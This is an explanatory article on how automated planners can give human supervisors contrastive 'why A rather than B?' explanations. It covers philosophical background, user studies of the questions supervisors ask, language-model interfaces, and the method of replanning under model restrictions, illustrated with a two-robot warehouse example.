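# Contrastive explanations from automated planners to human supervisors

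## What a planner does and what a contrastive question asks

An automated planner is an artificial intelligence program that works out in advance which actions will achieve a goal, in what order and at what times. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) lists electricity grids, air traffic control, mining and underwater robotics among the fields that use planners. People who must approve or oversee a proposed plan often want to know why it takes one course rather than another. A contrastive explanation answers that question by citing what makes the difference between the two courses.

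### Planning models, plans and metrics

A planner works from a planning model, a formal description of the task. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) divides this model into a domain and a problem. The domain contains the general rules, which define the properties and quantities a state of the world can have and the types of action that exist. The problem describes a particular case, including the objects, the starting state, the goals, a plan metric, and any time windows in which outside conditions change. Researchers usually write both in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

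Their running example is a warehouse with two robots, Tom and Jerry, and six shelves on a ring of paths. The drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2, shelf 2 to shelf 3, and so on back to shelf 1 take 4, 8, 5, 1, 3 and 4 units of time. Tom starts at shelf 5 and Jerry at shelf 3. Pallet 1 starts at shelf 3 and has to go to shelf 6, and pallet 2 starts at shelf 6 and has to go to shelf 1. A robot can unload a pallet only onto a shelf that either robot has already set up, and it cannot set up a shelf while holding a pallet. The two robots can never occupy the same location.

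Each action in the model has preconditions, which must hold for the robot to perform it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. For Tom to drive from shelf 5 to shelf 6, he must be at shelf 5, shelf 6 must be free, and a path must connect the two for the whole drive. Shelf 6 counts as occupied from the moment he sets off. When he arrives, 3 units later, shelf 5 becomes free.

A plan is a list of such actions with a start time for each. This is the one that Krarup and colleagues obtained, with times rounded to one decimal:

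| Start | Robot | Action | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Tom | drives from shelf 5 to shelf 6 | 3.0 |
| 0.0 | Jerry | loads pallet 1 at shelf 3 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | Jerry | drives from shelf 3 to shelf 4 | 5.0 |
| 3.0 | Tom | sets up shelf 6 | 1.0 |
| 4.0 | Tom | drives from shelf 6 to shelf 1 | 4.0 |
| 7.0 | Jerry | drives from shelf 4 to shelf 5 | 1.0 |
| 8.0 | Tom | sets up shelf 1 | 1.0 |
| 8.0 | Jerry | drives from shelf 5 to shelf 6 | 3.0 |
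| 9.0 | Tom | drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2 | 4.0 |
| 11.0 | Jerry | unloads pallet 1 at shelf 6 | 1.5 |
| 12.5 | Jerry | loads pallet 2 at shelf 6 | 2.0 |
| 14.5 | Jerry | drives from shelf 6 to shelf 1 | 4.0 |
| 18.5 | Jerry | unloads pallet 2 at shelf 1 | 1.5 |

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when they need to and the goals hold at the end. A model usually has many valid plans, and the plan metric is the number used to rank them. By default, the metric is the plan's total duration, so lower is better, but it can also include costs and the user's preferences. A plan π with metric M(π) is optimal if it is valid and no other valid plan π′ has M(π′) < M(π). The warehouse plan is optimal, with a metric of 20.003 (the thousandths come from tiny gaps between dependent steps).

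Borgo and colleagues warn that planners can't be expected to find optimal plans once a model includes time and real-valued quantities. Planning with numeric variables is undecidable, which means that no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. Even on solvable problems, the planner has limited time and memory. The plan a person is asked to approve is therefore usually valid and perhaps good, but it may not be optimal.

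### The supervisor, and what a plan leaves out

The supervisor is the person responsible for what the machines do. Supervisors approve, question and amend plans, and sometimes override them. Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, describes how this worked for NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers. Human planners placed activities on a timeline in a system called MAPGEN, which filled in details and enforced constraints. The planners could remove or reorder activities, and MAPGEN flagged any constraint that the change violated. Smith also notes that astronauts on the International Space Station may override a plan without using any software, by reordering its actions or substituting one resource for another.

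For all of these jobs, the plan itself provides little evidence, because it gives the means of reaching the goal but not the reasons for the choices. In the warehouse, for example, Tom has finished his work at time 9 but then drives to shelf 2, where there is no pallet and nothing for him to do. The table doesn't explain this move. Tom has to leave shelf 1 because Jerry must bring pallet 2 there later.

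A patient reader can work this out for a plan with thirteen actions, but in a long plan the step that justifies an action may come hours after it. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives an example from electricity supply, in which a planner reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon so that the network can meet the evening peak. By evening, demand is too high to reconfigure the network, so the planner has to make the change while the load is light. An operator looking only at the afternoon would see no reason for it.

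### Fact and foil

A contrastive question has the form "why A rather than B?". A is the fact, which is what the plan contains, and B is the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. People often leave the foil out, so the answer may address a different one. In the stock example, someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied that banks were where the money was. That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all.

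Tom's drive to shelf 2 shows the same thing in a plan. If someone asks why he went there rather than stay at shelf 1, the answer is that Jerry needs shelf 1. If they ask why he didn't go back to shelf 6 instead, the answer is that Jerry is already on his way there. Neither answer helps someone who asked the other question. A foil doesn't have to be a complete plan. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) treats "why is action a not in the plan?" as a partial foil, which covers every plan that contains a. The foil for "why this plan?" is all other plans.

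When someone asks "why?" without stating a foil, listeners seem to infer one by asking themselves what the questioner finds surprising now that the event has happened. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, gave 200 people fifteen short everyday stories, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group picked the foil that a questioner probably meant. Other groups judged what would happen next, which alternative was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated best with the chosen foils, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. Of four language models given the same task, Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two small models in 6 and 5. Every participant chose from three listed options,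 and none of the stories involved a planner, so inferring a supervisor's foil from a bare "why?" may well be harder.

Which cause answers a contrastive question depends on the foil. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton uses the example of a famine in India caused by both a drought and the government's failure to store food. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the failure to store food explains why it struck India rather than other countries. Lipton's difference condition is roughly that to explain why A rather than B, we must cite a cause of A that has no counterpart in the case of B.

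Lipton's requirement of a missing counterpart makes his condition stricter than the test that David Lewis, another philosopher, had proposed. Lewis's test requires only that the explainer cite a cause of A that would not have been a cause of B. In 1979 Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash passes his test even if Oxford had also invited him, although it would then not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Under Lipton's condition, the invitation explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite him.

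Contrastive answers are short because they leave out everything the fact and foil share. Every event has a long causal history, and most of it is useless to the person asking. Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, imagines students who explain their late essays by beginning with the Big Bang. A full causal account can also fail in practice. Most causes of a car's black smoke are also causes of its running at all, and an owner who removed one of those shared causes would only break the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. In the warehouse, a complete account of Tom's last drive would include all the travel times and loading rules, whereas the contrastive answer is that Jerry needs the shelf.

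Lipton admitted that his condition is straightforward to apply only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two countries or two patients. A rejected plan is not an actual case, since nobody carried it out. But the planner can use the same model to construct a plan that contains B, which provides the second case. This gives planning an advantage over everyday explanation. As early as 2012, Smith wrote that planning seems to make such counterfactual questions answerable.

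### Questions about a decision and questions about the planner

A local question, such as "Why does Tom drive to shelf 2?", concerns one decision in one plan. A global question, such as "How does the planner choose between robots?", concerns how the system works or the model behind it. Local questions tend to begin with "why", and global ones with "how" or "what".

An answer to a global question may describe the search algorithm, for instance with an interactive picture of the tree of options that the planner explored. Such a description is almost worthless for a local question, where the questioner wants a specific piece of knowledge that they lack and believe the system has. Many planners pick actions that reduce an estimated distance to the goal, but Fox and colleagues point out that answering "because it got me closer to the goal" only states the obvious.

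The kind of question people ask depends on how well they know the system. Krarup and colleagues report that when engineers automated drilling with a planner, users in early development mostly asked global questions, to check that the model was right. As their trust grew, they asked more about particular actions and the alternatives to them. A supervisor in daily operation mostly has questions of this second kind, which contrastive explanations answer best.

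### How the idea reached planning research

Smith came to the subject through the rovers' daily planning. In the first year of operations, a roomful of scientists and engineers met each Martian night to decide the next day's activities. They wanted more than the rover's time, energy and data storage allowed, and they disagreed about what mattered. They also discovered their preferences by looking at options, rather than arriving with a finished list of goals. Smith concluded that planning should be iterative. The planner should be used early, propose a plan, accept a constraint such as "do A before 4pm", and propose again.

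Smith sorted users' questions about plans by difficulty. "Why is activity A in the plan?" is fairly easy to answer by tracing which later steps or goals depend on A. "What would happen if I delayed this action until 4pm?" requires changing the plan and simulating the result. A useful reply might be that three later actions would be delayed and the rover could no longer photograph a certain rock in direct sunlight. "Why wasn't this resource used instead of that one?" might require running the planner again with an added constraint and comparing the two plans. Krarup and colleagues later formalised this procedure as model restriction. Smith found the existing literature on explaining plans surprisingly sparse.

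Fox and colleagues set out a research agenda based on six questions that a planner should be able to answer: why did you do that, why didn't you do something else, why is your proposal better than mine, why can't you do that, why do I need to replan now, and why don't I need to replan now? They noted that people who ask the first question often mean the second. Someone who asks "why did you do A?" about a short, readable plan usually means "I would have done B", so the planner should show that B leads to a flawed plan or to one that is no better. They also argued that planning is well suited to explanation because modellers customarily describe only what actions do, without hints on how to search. A supervisor can therefore follow an explanation in terms of the model without knowing how the planner works.

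In the same year, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complained that researchers in explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He reported that people's why-questions are contrastive, that people expect one or two selected causes instead of a complete list, and that they treat explanation as part of a conversation, fitted to what the listener already believes. His evidence came from people explaining ordinary events to each other, but it gave planning researchers good reason to expect contrastive questions from supervisors. Krarup and colleagues later checked this expectation with people watching plans unfold.

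### Three answers to "why not B?"

The first possible answer is that B is impossible. Suppose a supervisor asks why Tom sets up shelf 6, rather than Jerry doing it when he arrives with pallet 1. The answer is that no robot can set up a shelf while it holds a pallet. This answer is conclusive when the planner can prove it, but often it cannot. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies systems that mix discrete actions with continuously changing quantities. When a planner finds no plan for such a system, it may be unclear whether none exists or the search failed. The supervisor should know whether the planner has proved B impossible or only failed to find a way to do it.

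In other cases, B is possible but worse. Tom reaches shelf 6, where pallet 2 is, at time 3, so a supervisor might ask why he doesn't take the pallet to shelf 1 himself. He would first have to set up shelf 1 with empty hands and then come back for the pallet. Including setting up shelf 6, his errands alone would take 20.5 units of time, more than the 20.003 of the whole plan, and Jerry would have to keep clear of shelf 6 in the meantime. "Worse" always means worse by some metric. As Fox and colleagues observe, one plan may take longer but cost less, and a supervisor who cares about money will not accept an explanation based on time. With several competing objectives, sometimes neither plan is better overall.

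The remaining answer is that B is as good or better, and the planner did not find it or had no reason to prefer it. Suppose the supervisor asks why Tom leaves shelf 1 at time 9 rather than at time 10. The planner had no reason to prefer 9, since shelf 1 would still be free before Jerry sets off for it at 14.5 and the total would stay the same. Fox and colleagues accept a tie as an adequate defence of the original plan, but a tie is no argument against B, so the supervisor may as well have B if they prefer it. When B is better, Krarup and colleagues recommend admitting it and showing which differences improved the metric. One benefit of letting people ask, according to Borgo and colleagues, is that a domain expert's suggestion may improve the final plan.

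All three answers hold only within the planner's model, which may be wrong about the warehouse floor or may differ from the supervisor's own understanding of it (a problem researchers call model reconciliation). Krarup and colleagues therefore allow for a supervisor who hears the answers, decides that the model or the planner's reasoning is deficient, and keeps their own plan.

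## How supervisors put the question

To answer "why A rather than B?", a planner needs B stated as an exact constraint on the plan, but people often leave B out. Krarup and colleagues therefore began by finding out what people ask when they can phrase their questions freely.

### What people asked about three plans

Krarup and colleagues paid 15 people from outside the field of planning to watch three animated plans and write down their questions. In one video, a family of five crosses a river in a boat, following rules about how they may sail it. In another, trucks and aeroplanes deliver six packages, and in the third, a robot arranges objects on a grid. The researchers described each scenario in detail beforehand because they wanted questions from people who understood the task. Participants rewatched each video until they had nothing new to ask.

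They wrote 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, six "what" and five "how". The researchers fitted 151 of the "why" questions into seven contrastive types. The table gives the counts, with warehouse questions added as illustrations.

| Type of question | Count | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan include A, rather than leave it out? | 75 | Why does Tom set up shelf 6? |
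| Why does the plan use A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Why does Tom leave shelf 6 for shelf 1, rather than load pallet 2? |
| Why does the plan leave A out, rather than include it? | 17 | Why doesn't Tom unload pallet 2 at shelf 1? |
| Why does A come before B, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 | Why does Tom set up shelf 6 before shelf 1? |
| Why does A happen outside a time window, rather than only within it? | 6 | Why does Tom set up shelf 1 at time 8, rather than only between times 10 and 14? |
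| Why does A happen at this time, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | 6 | Why does Tom set up shelf 1 at time 8, rather than at least 8 units later? |
| Why does A not happen within a time window, rather than happen within it? | 2 | Why doesn't Jerry load pallet 2 between times 5 and 10? |

The other 17 were the "what" and "how" questions and six "why" questions that had nothing to do with the plan. One participant, for instance, asked why a pink square had changed to green, which was a question about the animation. Only 14 of the 168 questions were about the time of an action. Supervisors with deadlines might ask more of these.

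### Stated and unstated foils

The preference for "why" questions seems reliable in this setting. For the first video, the researchers did not limit participants to asking about decisions or actions in the plan, and 65 of the 67 questions were still "why" questions. They did set that limit for the second and third videos, which encourages "why" questions. Their significance test adds little evidence because it compares the counts with an equal split between "what", "how" and "why", which nobody would expect, and treats the 168 questions as independent although only 15 people wrote them.

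The claim that the questions were contrastive depends heavily on how the researchers sorted them. One participant asked why the Son had swapped places with the Fisherman, and added that the Fisherman should have picked up the Daughter. Because the participant stated the foil, the question counts as "A rather than B". When a participant gave no alternative, the researchers supplied one by negating the fact, so "why did it do A?" became "why A, rather than not A?". This produced the largest type, with 75 questions. Under that rule, every "why" question about an action is contrastive, so the total of 151 can't show whether the participants had an alternative in mind.

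Some supervisors who ask a plain "why" question may have no foil in mind. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber, who study types of explanation, deny that every such question has a hidden foil. In their view, some questions ask for the unbroken chain of causes that led to a fact. A supervisor who asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 may only want to know what the shelf is for. The planner can answer, without constructing an alternative plan, that Jerry can then unload pallet 1 there.

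A stricter count would include only the 52 questions that name an action missing from the plan. In 35 of these, supervisors proposed a different action, and in the other 17 they asked about an absent one. The 52 make up a third of the "why" questions, though some of the questions about order and timing may belong with them.

A larger study of household robots found a similar share. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing chores, and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask the robot. Of the "why" questions, 28% stated a contrast, such as why the robot had picked an orange instead of another fruit.

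In that study, however, "why" questions made up only 9.8% of the total. People asked more often about the details of what the robot had done (21.4%), what else it could do (12.6%) and how well the task had gone (10.7%). When they rated the importance of each question, they put questions about how the robot would handle problems and make sure it acted correctly first, and "why" questions second from last.

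The difference probably reflects what the two groups already knew. Krarup and colleagues had explained the task and its rules to their participants. Participants in the household study watched clips averaging 35 seconds, mostly of machines they had never used, and half of their questions were supposed to go beyond the clip. Novices in this group were the most likely to ask about simple facts. A supervisor who works with the same planner every day is closer to the first group, but neither study recruited supervisors.

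Some questions in the other categories also contain foils. "Can you do that faster?" proposes an alternative without using the word "why", so an interface that accepts only "why" questions would miss it.

### Menus, partial plans and edits

A menu is the surest way to get an exact foil. In the interface that Krarup and colleagues built, the user selects a plan, chooses one of the seven question types and fills in the action and objects involved. Each type has a definite foil, so the planner never has to infer one. Twenty volunteers used the interface on the warehouse plan and asked between one and ten questions each, mostly about adding or removing an action.

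The drawback is that users must think in the planner's terms. Suppose a supervisor wants to know why pallet 1 takes so long to get from shelf 3 to shelf 6. This question is about the time between two actions, and the model has no way to express a limit on that time. The supervisor can approximate it by asking a series of questions that force the two actions closer together. In principle, a long enough series can single out any valid plan, but the supervisor has to work out which questions to ask and in what order. Designers can also add question types to the menu, though each addition gives the user more to read. Sarwar, for example, adds types that limit how often an action occurs or challenge the length of the whole plan.

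A supervisor can express several expectations at once with a partial plan, which is a set of actions with some constraints on their order. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) lets a fire chief build one by choosing actions from a drop-down list, or by speaking the full action names and confirming the transcript. This suits an expert who already has part of a plan in mind, but someone who only finds one step odd would have to do a good deal of planning to use it.

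Supervisors can also ask "why not B here?" by changing the plan on the screen. They point to a step and choose another action, and the planner works out the rest from there. This is a natural way to ask, and it requires no knowledge of question types. Fox and colleagues suggest letting people insert several actions, with an explanation after each.

The drawback is that an edit specifies one action but not its purpose. Borgo and colleagues warn that the planner may undo the change. If a supervisor sends Tom from shelf 6 to shelf 5 instead of shelf 1 at time 4, the planner can drive him straight back to shelf 6 and carry on much as before. The new plan contains the edit, but it doesn't show whether going to shelf 5 could have been useful. Changing a single step is also a poor way to express "never use shelf 4" or "finish by noon", since those foils concern the whole plan.

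### From a sentence to a formal question

Supervisors who can ask in their own words don't need to know the menu or the names of the actions, but a program has to turn their sentence into a formal question. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built such a program from language models. Their planner has more goals than it can achieve together, and the user decides which ones the next plan must meet. The foil here is usually a goal that the current plan misses. In their small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but no plan can include both dinner and the match because they fall in the same evening.

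The system handles six types of question, which the researchers collected by interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. If no plan can meet the chosen goals, the user can ask why, or how to make the task solvable. If there is a plan, the user can ask why it misses a goal, what would happen if they insisted on that goal, whether it is possible, and how to achieve it. The researchers took "can I?" to mean "can I, without giving up anything the plan already achieves?". Human planners had never considered dropping a goal when they answered such questions.

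Four components handle the wording. They all run on the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, but each has its own instructions and a few worked examples.

The question suggester runs before the user types anything. Its input includes the goals the user has insisted on, the goals the plan meets and misses, and the questions the user has already asked. It outputs one to three suggested questions, which appear as buttons.

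The question translator assigns whatever the user clicks or types to one of the six question types and matches any goals mentioned to those already on the list. "How can I find time to cook dinner?" becomes a "how" question about the goal of cooking dinner. One sentence can also become several formal questions. For example, "Can I enforce more goals?" becomes a separate question for each goal the user hasn't yet enforced. The translator replies directly to general messages such as "What do I have to do?" and sends follow-up questions about an earlier answer to the component that writes the explanations.

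If the user mentions a goal that isn't on the list, the goal translator uses the planning model's vocabulary to write it as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold at certain times or always. For example, "Never bring kids shopping" becomes the condition that no child is at the store at any point in the plan. If the vocabulary can't express the goal, the translator marks it as unsupported.

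A conventional program without a language model then computes the answer from the minimal conflicts, the smallest sets of goals that no plan can achieve together. For the dinner question, it returns the match as the goal to give up. The explanation translator turns this result into a sentence telling the parent to cancel the match. When the program returns many conflicts, the translator also selects or summarises them.

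Because the conventional program does the reasoning about goals, the language models can introduce errors only in translation. The question translator may misinterpret the user's question, or the explanation translator may misstate the result. A misinterpreted question is hard to notice because the user receives a correct answer to a different question. The interface therefore shows its interpretation of the question before giving the answer.

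### Typed questions against templates

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people with no particular expertise in planning. The language-model interface was used by 66 of them, while the other 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and received template answers. Everyone had 15 minutes to choose among 19 goals for a family, such as homework, tennis training and a trip to the hairdresser. Each goal was worth one to three points, and participants earned a bonus for getting close to the best achievable total, or utility, of 27. The language models had no information about the points, so people had to weigh the goals themselves. The researchers switched off the goal translator so that everyone solved the same problem.

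The interface made hardly any difference to the plans. Mean utility was 20.8 with the language models and 20.5 with the templates, with a standard deviation of more than 4 in both groups. Ten people in the language-model group and nine in the template group reached the maximum. The language-model group did rate its interface as more helpful, both for improving the plan and for making the task easier. The study had no group without explanations, so it compares two ways of asking but can't show whether asking is worthwhile.

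The interface changed how people asked questions. The language-model group asked an average of 11.4 questions each, compared with 22.8 in the template group. But those 11.4 questions produced 41.7 queries to the explanation program, probably because people often clicked a suggestion asking whether any other goals would fit, which triggers one query for each remaining goal. The language-model group got more from the program with less typing and clicking, but their plans were no better.

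In the language-model group, people who asked more questions also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.33, but there was no such link in the template group. The conversation may have helped those who used it most, or keen participants may both ask more questions and plan better.

The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the question translator had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Most of the errors were needless requests for clarification or new questions mistaken for follow-ups, and the user typically had to ask again. This is inconvenient, but less harmful than a confident answer about the wrong goal.

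The 91% comes from a fairly easy test. With the goal translator off, the question translator only had to match sentences to 19 known goals, and many of the sampled questions were probably suggestions written by the same language model. But the researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, partly for its speed and low cost, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. The researchers didn't measure how accurately the explanation translator reported the results.

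The researchers added the question suggester after a pilot study in which lay users struggled to form questions, asked a narrow range of them, and consulted the explanations less than intended. In the main study, users in the language-model group could type any question, but 61.7% of their questions came from the few suggestions offered. Choosing from suggestions may be a good way to get to know a plan. For a supervisor who has to approve one, the risk is that the suggestions cover what the system can answer and miss what worries the supervisor. The researchers suspect that domain experts would ask more complex questions of their own, but they haven't yet tested this.

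### When the foil is unclear

Speakers often signal the foil by stressing a word. "Why did *Tom* set up shelf 6?" suggests that Jerry could have done it, while "Why did Tom set up *shelf 6*?" suggests that Tom could have set up another shelf. As Besch and Gerstenberg point out, a typed question loses this cue. An interface that receives only the words has to use a default foil, guess, or ask the supervisor.

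*A User-Centred Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes two default foils. One is the negation of the fact, which Krarup and colleagues used to sort their questions. It is always available, but it covers every plan without the action, so the planner may not find the one the supervisor had in mind. The other is whatever usually happens in such a situation. This requires a record of what is normal, and it may still be the wrong foil, since Besch and Gerstenberg found that prior expectation was not the best guide to the intended foil.

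Both defaults also assume that the foil is something that didn't happen. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller separates questions with this kind of foil from those that compare the fact with another actual case. For example, a warehouse supervisor might ask why Jerry carries two pallets while Tom carries none. The supervisor is comparing the two robots rather than proposing a different plan, so the answer lies in how their situations differ. None of the seven question types covers this, though anyone watching several machines at once has many occasions to ask it.

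Sometimes one short reply can cover all the likely foils. For Tom's drive to shelf 2, the interface can cover both by saying that Jerry needs shelf 1 later and is already on his way to shelf 6. Otherwise, the interface can answer the most plausible foil and state which one it assumed, so that the supervisor can correct it.

When no reading of a question stands out, the interface should ask the supervisor what they meant. Fouilhé and colleagues instructed their question translator to reply to the user directly whenever the user's meaning was unclear. Besch and Gerstenberg likewise conclude that people may have to state the foil explicitly when they ask a chatbot "why" questions. Asking also has a drawback, since some requests for clarification in the 131-person study were needless. Listing two or three candidate foils for the supervisor to pick from would at least keep the exchange short.

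Even an exact foil can leave the supervisor's purpose unclear. Krarup and colleagues imagine someone asking why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4. The planner can add that action, but neither pallet has to go to shelf 4, so the new plan may have Tom set up the shelf for no reason. The supervisor would then learn only that an unnecessary action takes time, which they probably already knew. It would be better to ask what they want to use the shelf for.

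## Answering by planning again with the alternative imposed

In model restriction, Krarup and colleagues add the foil to the planning model as an extra requirement and run the same planner again. The supervisor then sees the new plan, called a hypothetical plan, beside the original.

### How a foil becomes a planning problem

Formally, the foil is a constraint φ that any plan either satisfies or fails, such as "Tom loads pallet 2 at some point". The constraint operator × combines a planning model Π with φ to produce a restricted model Π × φ. By definition, any plan for Π × φ is a plan for Π that also satisfies φ, so a hypothetical plan must obey the original rules as well as the foil.

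PDDL has no direct way to say that a plan must contain a certain action. A program has to express the constraint through ordinary facts, actions and goals, a step known as compilation. For the question "why is action a not used?", it makes three changes to the model:

1. It adds a new fact, "has done a", which is false at the start.
2. It gives the action an extra effect, which makes this fact true when the action ends.
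3. It adds the fact to the goals, so that G becomes G′ = G ∪ {has done a}.

Suppose the supervisor asks why Tom doesn't load pallet 2 at shelf 6. In the restricted model, every loading action leaves a record of the robot, the pallet and the shelf, and the goals include the record for Tom, pallet 2 and shelf 6. Only that loading action can produce this record, so every valid plan must include the action. No other action depends on the record, so the rest of the warehouse works as before.

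The program handles the other question types similarly. To forbid an action, it adds a fact that is true at the start, must still be true at the end, and becomes false if a robot performs the action. To put one action before another, it makes the earlier action produce a fact that the later one requires. To restrict an action to a time window, it adds a fact that is true only during the window and makes the action require that fact.

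The result is an ordinary planning problem, which the supervisor's usual planner can solve without modification. A separate program called VAL then checks the hypothetical plan against the original model, because a supervisor who trusts that model has no reason to accept a plan that works only in an altered one. The interface shows both plans with their metrics, colouring unchanged actions blue, rescheduled ones green, new ones yellow and removed ones red.

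The method treats the planner as a black box, so it works with many planners. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of their article that, for the same reason, it can't directly answer questions about how the planner searched.

### What the warehouse plans show

These are the results for several foils in the warehouse, where the original plan takes 20.003 units of time:

| Foil imposed on the plan | Total time | Increase |
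|---|---|---|
| Tom loads pallet 2 at shelf 6 | 23.502 | 3.5 |
| Tom does not drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2 | 23.502 | 3.5 |
| Tom sets up shelf 4 | 23.004 | 3.0 |
| Tom sets up shelf 4, and this helps to achieve a goal | 29.003 | 9.0 |
| Jerry unloads pallet 2 before pallet 1, rather than after | 27.503 | 7.5 |
| Tom sets up shelf 1 at least 8 units later | 27.501 | 7.5 |

When Tom has to load pallet 2, he first sets up both shelves, as in the original plan. At time 9 he drives back to shelf 6, collects the pallet and takes it to shelf 1, where he finishes at 20.5. Jerry arrives at shelf 5 with pallet 1 at time 8 but can't set off for shelf 6 until Tom reaches shelf 1 at time 19. Jerry's last drive and unloading take another 4.5 units, so the whole plan takes 23.5.

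The planner returned the same plan when the foil was that Tom should not drive to shelf 2. The reason this time is that Tom has no other convenient way to clear shelf 1 for Jerry, so he might as well deliver the pallet himself. A supervisor who asked both questions would have to find a different reason for each in the same thirteen lines.

The wording of a foil can also change the answer completely. Suppose the supervisor asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 at time 3 rather than loading pallet 2 then. Here the program keeps the original plan up to the disputed action, applies the replacement, and plans from the resulting state. It represents any action still in progress, such as Jerry's drive to shelf 4, as a change that will happen at a fixed time. By time 5 both robots are holding pallets and nobody has set up a shelf. No plan can reach the goals, because a robot can't set up a shelf while holding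 a pallet and needs a shelf that has been set up to put the pallet down.

So loading pallet 2 at some point makes the plan 3.5 units worse, while loading it at time 3 is impossible. That impossibility depends on Jerry having already picked up pallet 1. This type of restricted model excludes every plan that begins differently, including any that might have made the supervisor's suggestion possible. The definition of the constraint operator permits this because it requires every plan for the restricted model to satisfy the foil, but doesn't require the model to allow every plan that satisfies the foil.

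### Foils met only in name

When the planner had to include the pointless set-up of shelf 4, Tom drove there from shelf 5, set it up, drove back, and carried on as in the original plan. The detour took 3 units, but the resulting total of 23.004 doesn't show whether shelf 4 could be useful.

Krarup and colleagues therefore tried a stricter compilation, in which the action must help to achieve a goal. The compilation marks the facts that the imposed action produces, then marks the results of any action that relies on a marked fact. At least one goal must be marked at the end, so a chain of actions must link the imposed action to that goal.

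The planner met this requirement with a plan of 29.003 units. Tom sets up shelf 4, fetches pallet 1 from shelf 3, unloads it at shelf 4, picks it up again, and takes it to shelf 6. Each step depends on the one before, so removing only the set-up would make the plan invalid. But the plan would still work if Tom skipped the set-up, the unloading and the second pick-up together. To rule out such redundant actions, the planner would have to forbid one of them, plan again, and repeat until it found a real use for the shelf or ran out of possibilities.

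A plan with this kind of padding can take less than 29.003 units. In the 23.004 plan, Jerry already stops at shelf 4 with pallet 1 and later waits for Tom to clear shelf 6. Unloading and reloading the pallet at shelf 4 would take 3.5 units, 2 of which he would otherwise spend waiting, so the total would be about 24.5. The chain from shelf 4 to the goal would be the same. A supervisor who read the published answer as the time added by using shelf 4 would overestimate even the time added by using it pointlessly.

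The planner can also satisfy a sensible foil with pointless actions. Tom is required to load pallet 2 but not to deliver it, so he could lift it at shelf 6, put it straight back and leave the delivery to Jerry. This would delay everything by 3.5 units, so the total would again be about 23.5. The planner happened to return the plan in which Tom makes the delivery, but the two plans score almost the same on the metric.

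The supervisor wanted to know what would happen if Jerry made both deliveries in the reverse order. In the hypothetical plan, Tom delivers pallet 1 and Jerry never unloads it, so the ordering constraint doesn't apply and the supervisor's question goes unanswered.

Hypothetical plans can also contain changes unrelated to the foil. When Tom had to set up shelf 1 at least 8 units later, Jerry also set up shelf 3 in the new plan, although nobody uses that shelf. This added no time, because Jerry had to wait for Tom later on. The constraint allowed Tom to begin at time 16, but he began at 17 in the plan, which accounts for one of the 7.5 extra units. The interface would highlight Jerry's useless action in the same way as the changes the foil made necessary.

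One way to reduce such noise would be to repair the original plan, keeping as much of it as possible, instead of making a new one. Krarup and colleagues mention this option but give it low priority because they don't want to sacrifice plan quality to preserve the old structure. However, a supervisor trying to see what the foil changed might learn more easily from a slightly worse plan with fewer irrelevant differences.

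### Asking again

A supervisor who isn't satisfied with a hypothetical plan can add another constraint. The restricted models form a tree rooted at the original model Π. One branch might lead from Π to Π × φ₁, where Jerry may not drive from shelf 4 to shelf 5, and then to Π × φ₁ × φ₂, which adds a second constraint. The supervisor can return to any earlier model and start a new branch.

The supervisor can improve on some of the unhelpful answers above by asking further questions. After seeing Tom deliver pallet 1, they can require Jerry to unload it while keeping the constraint on the order. They can also ban one action and require another, which in effect replaces the first with the second but leaves the planner free to choose the time and to change the earlier part of the plan.

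The questioning may end with the supervisor accepting the latest plan, returning to the original after seeing that the alternatives are worse, choosing a plan from in between, or rejecting them all. The program has no record of what the supervisor believes, so it can't distinguish between these endings. A supervisor might stop because they understand the plan, because they have misunderstood it, or because they are tired of asking.

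### How long the answers take

This kind of conversation is practical only if replanning is quick. Krarup and colleagues measured the delay on benchmark problems about scheduling astronauts' work, stacking crates at depots, and operating lifts in a building. They took four problems from each set and generated ten random questions of each of the seven types for every problem, which gave 840 restricted problems. The planner, POPF, had three minutes for each, or six for one difficult depot problem.

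For each of the twelve original problems, the median increase in planning time was less than 4 seconds. These times cover planning only up to the first plan found, and they exclude restricted problems for which the planner found no plan. The largest increase was 117 seconds, for a question that removed an action in the difficult depot problem. Without any restriction, that problem took 245 seconds, and one replacement question reduced this to almost nothing because it fixed part of the plan in advance and left less to solve.

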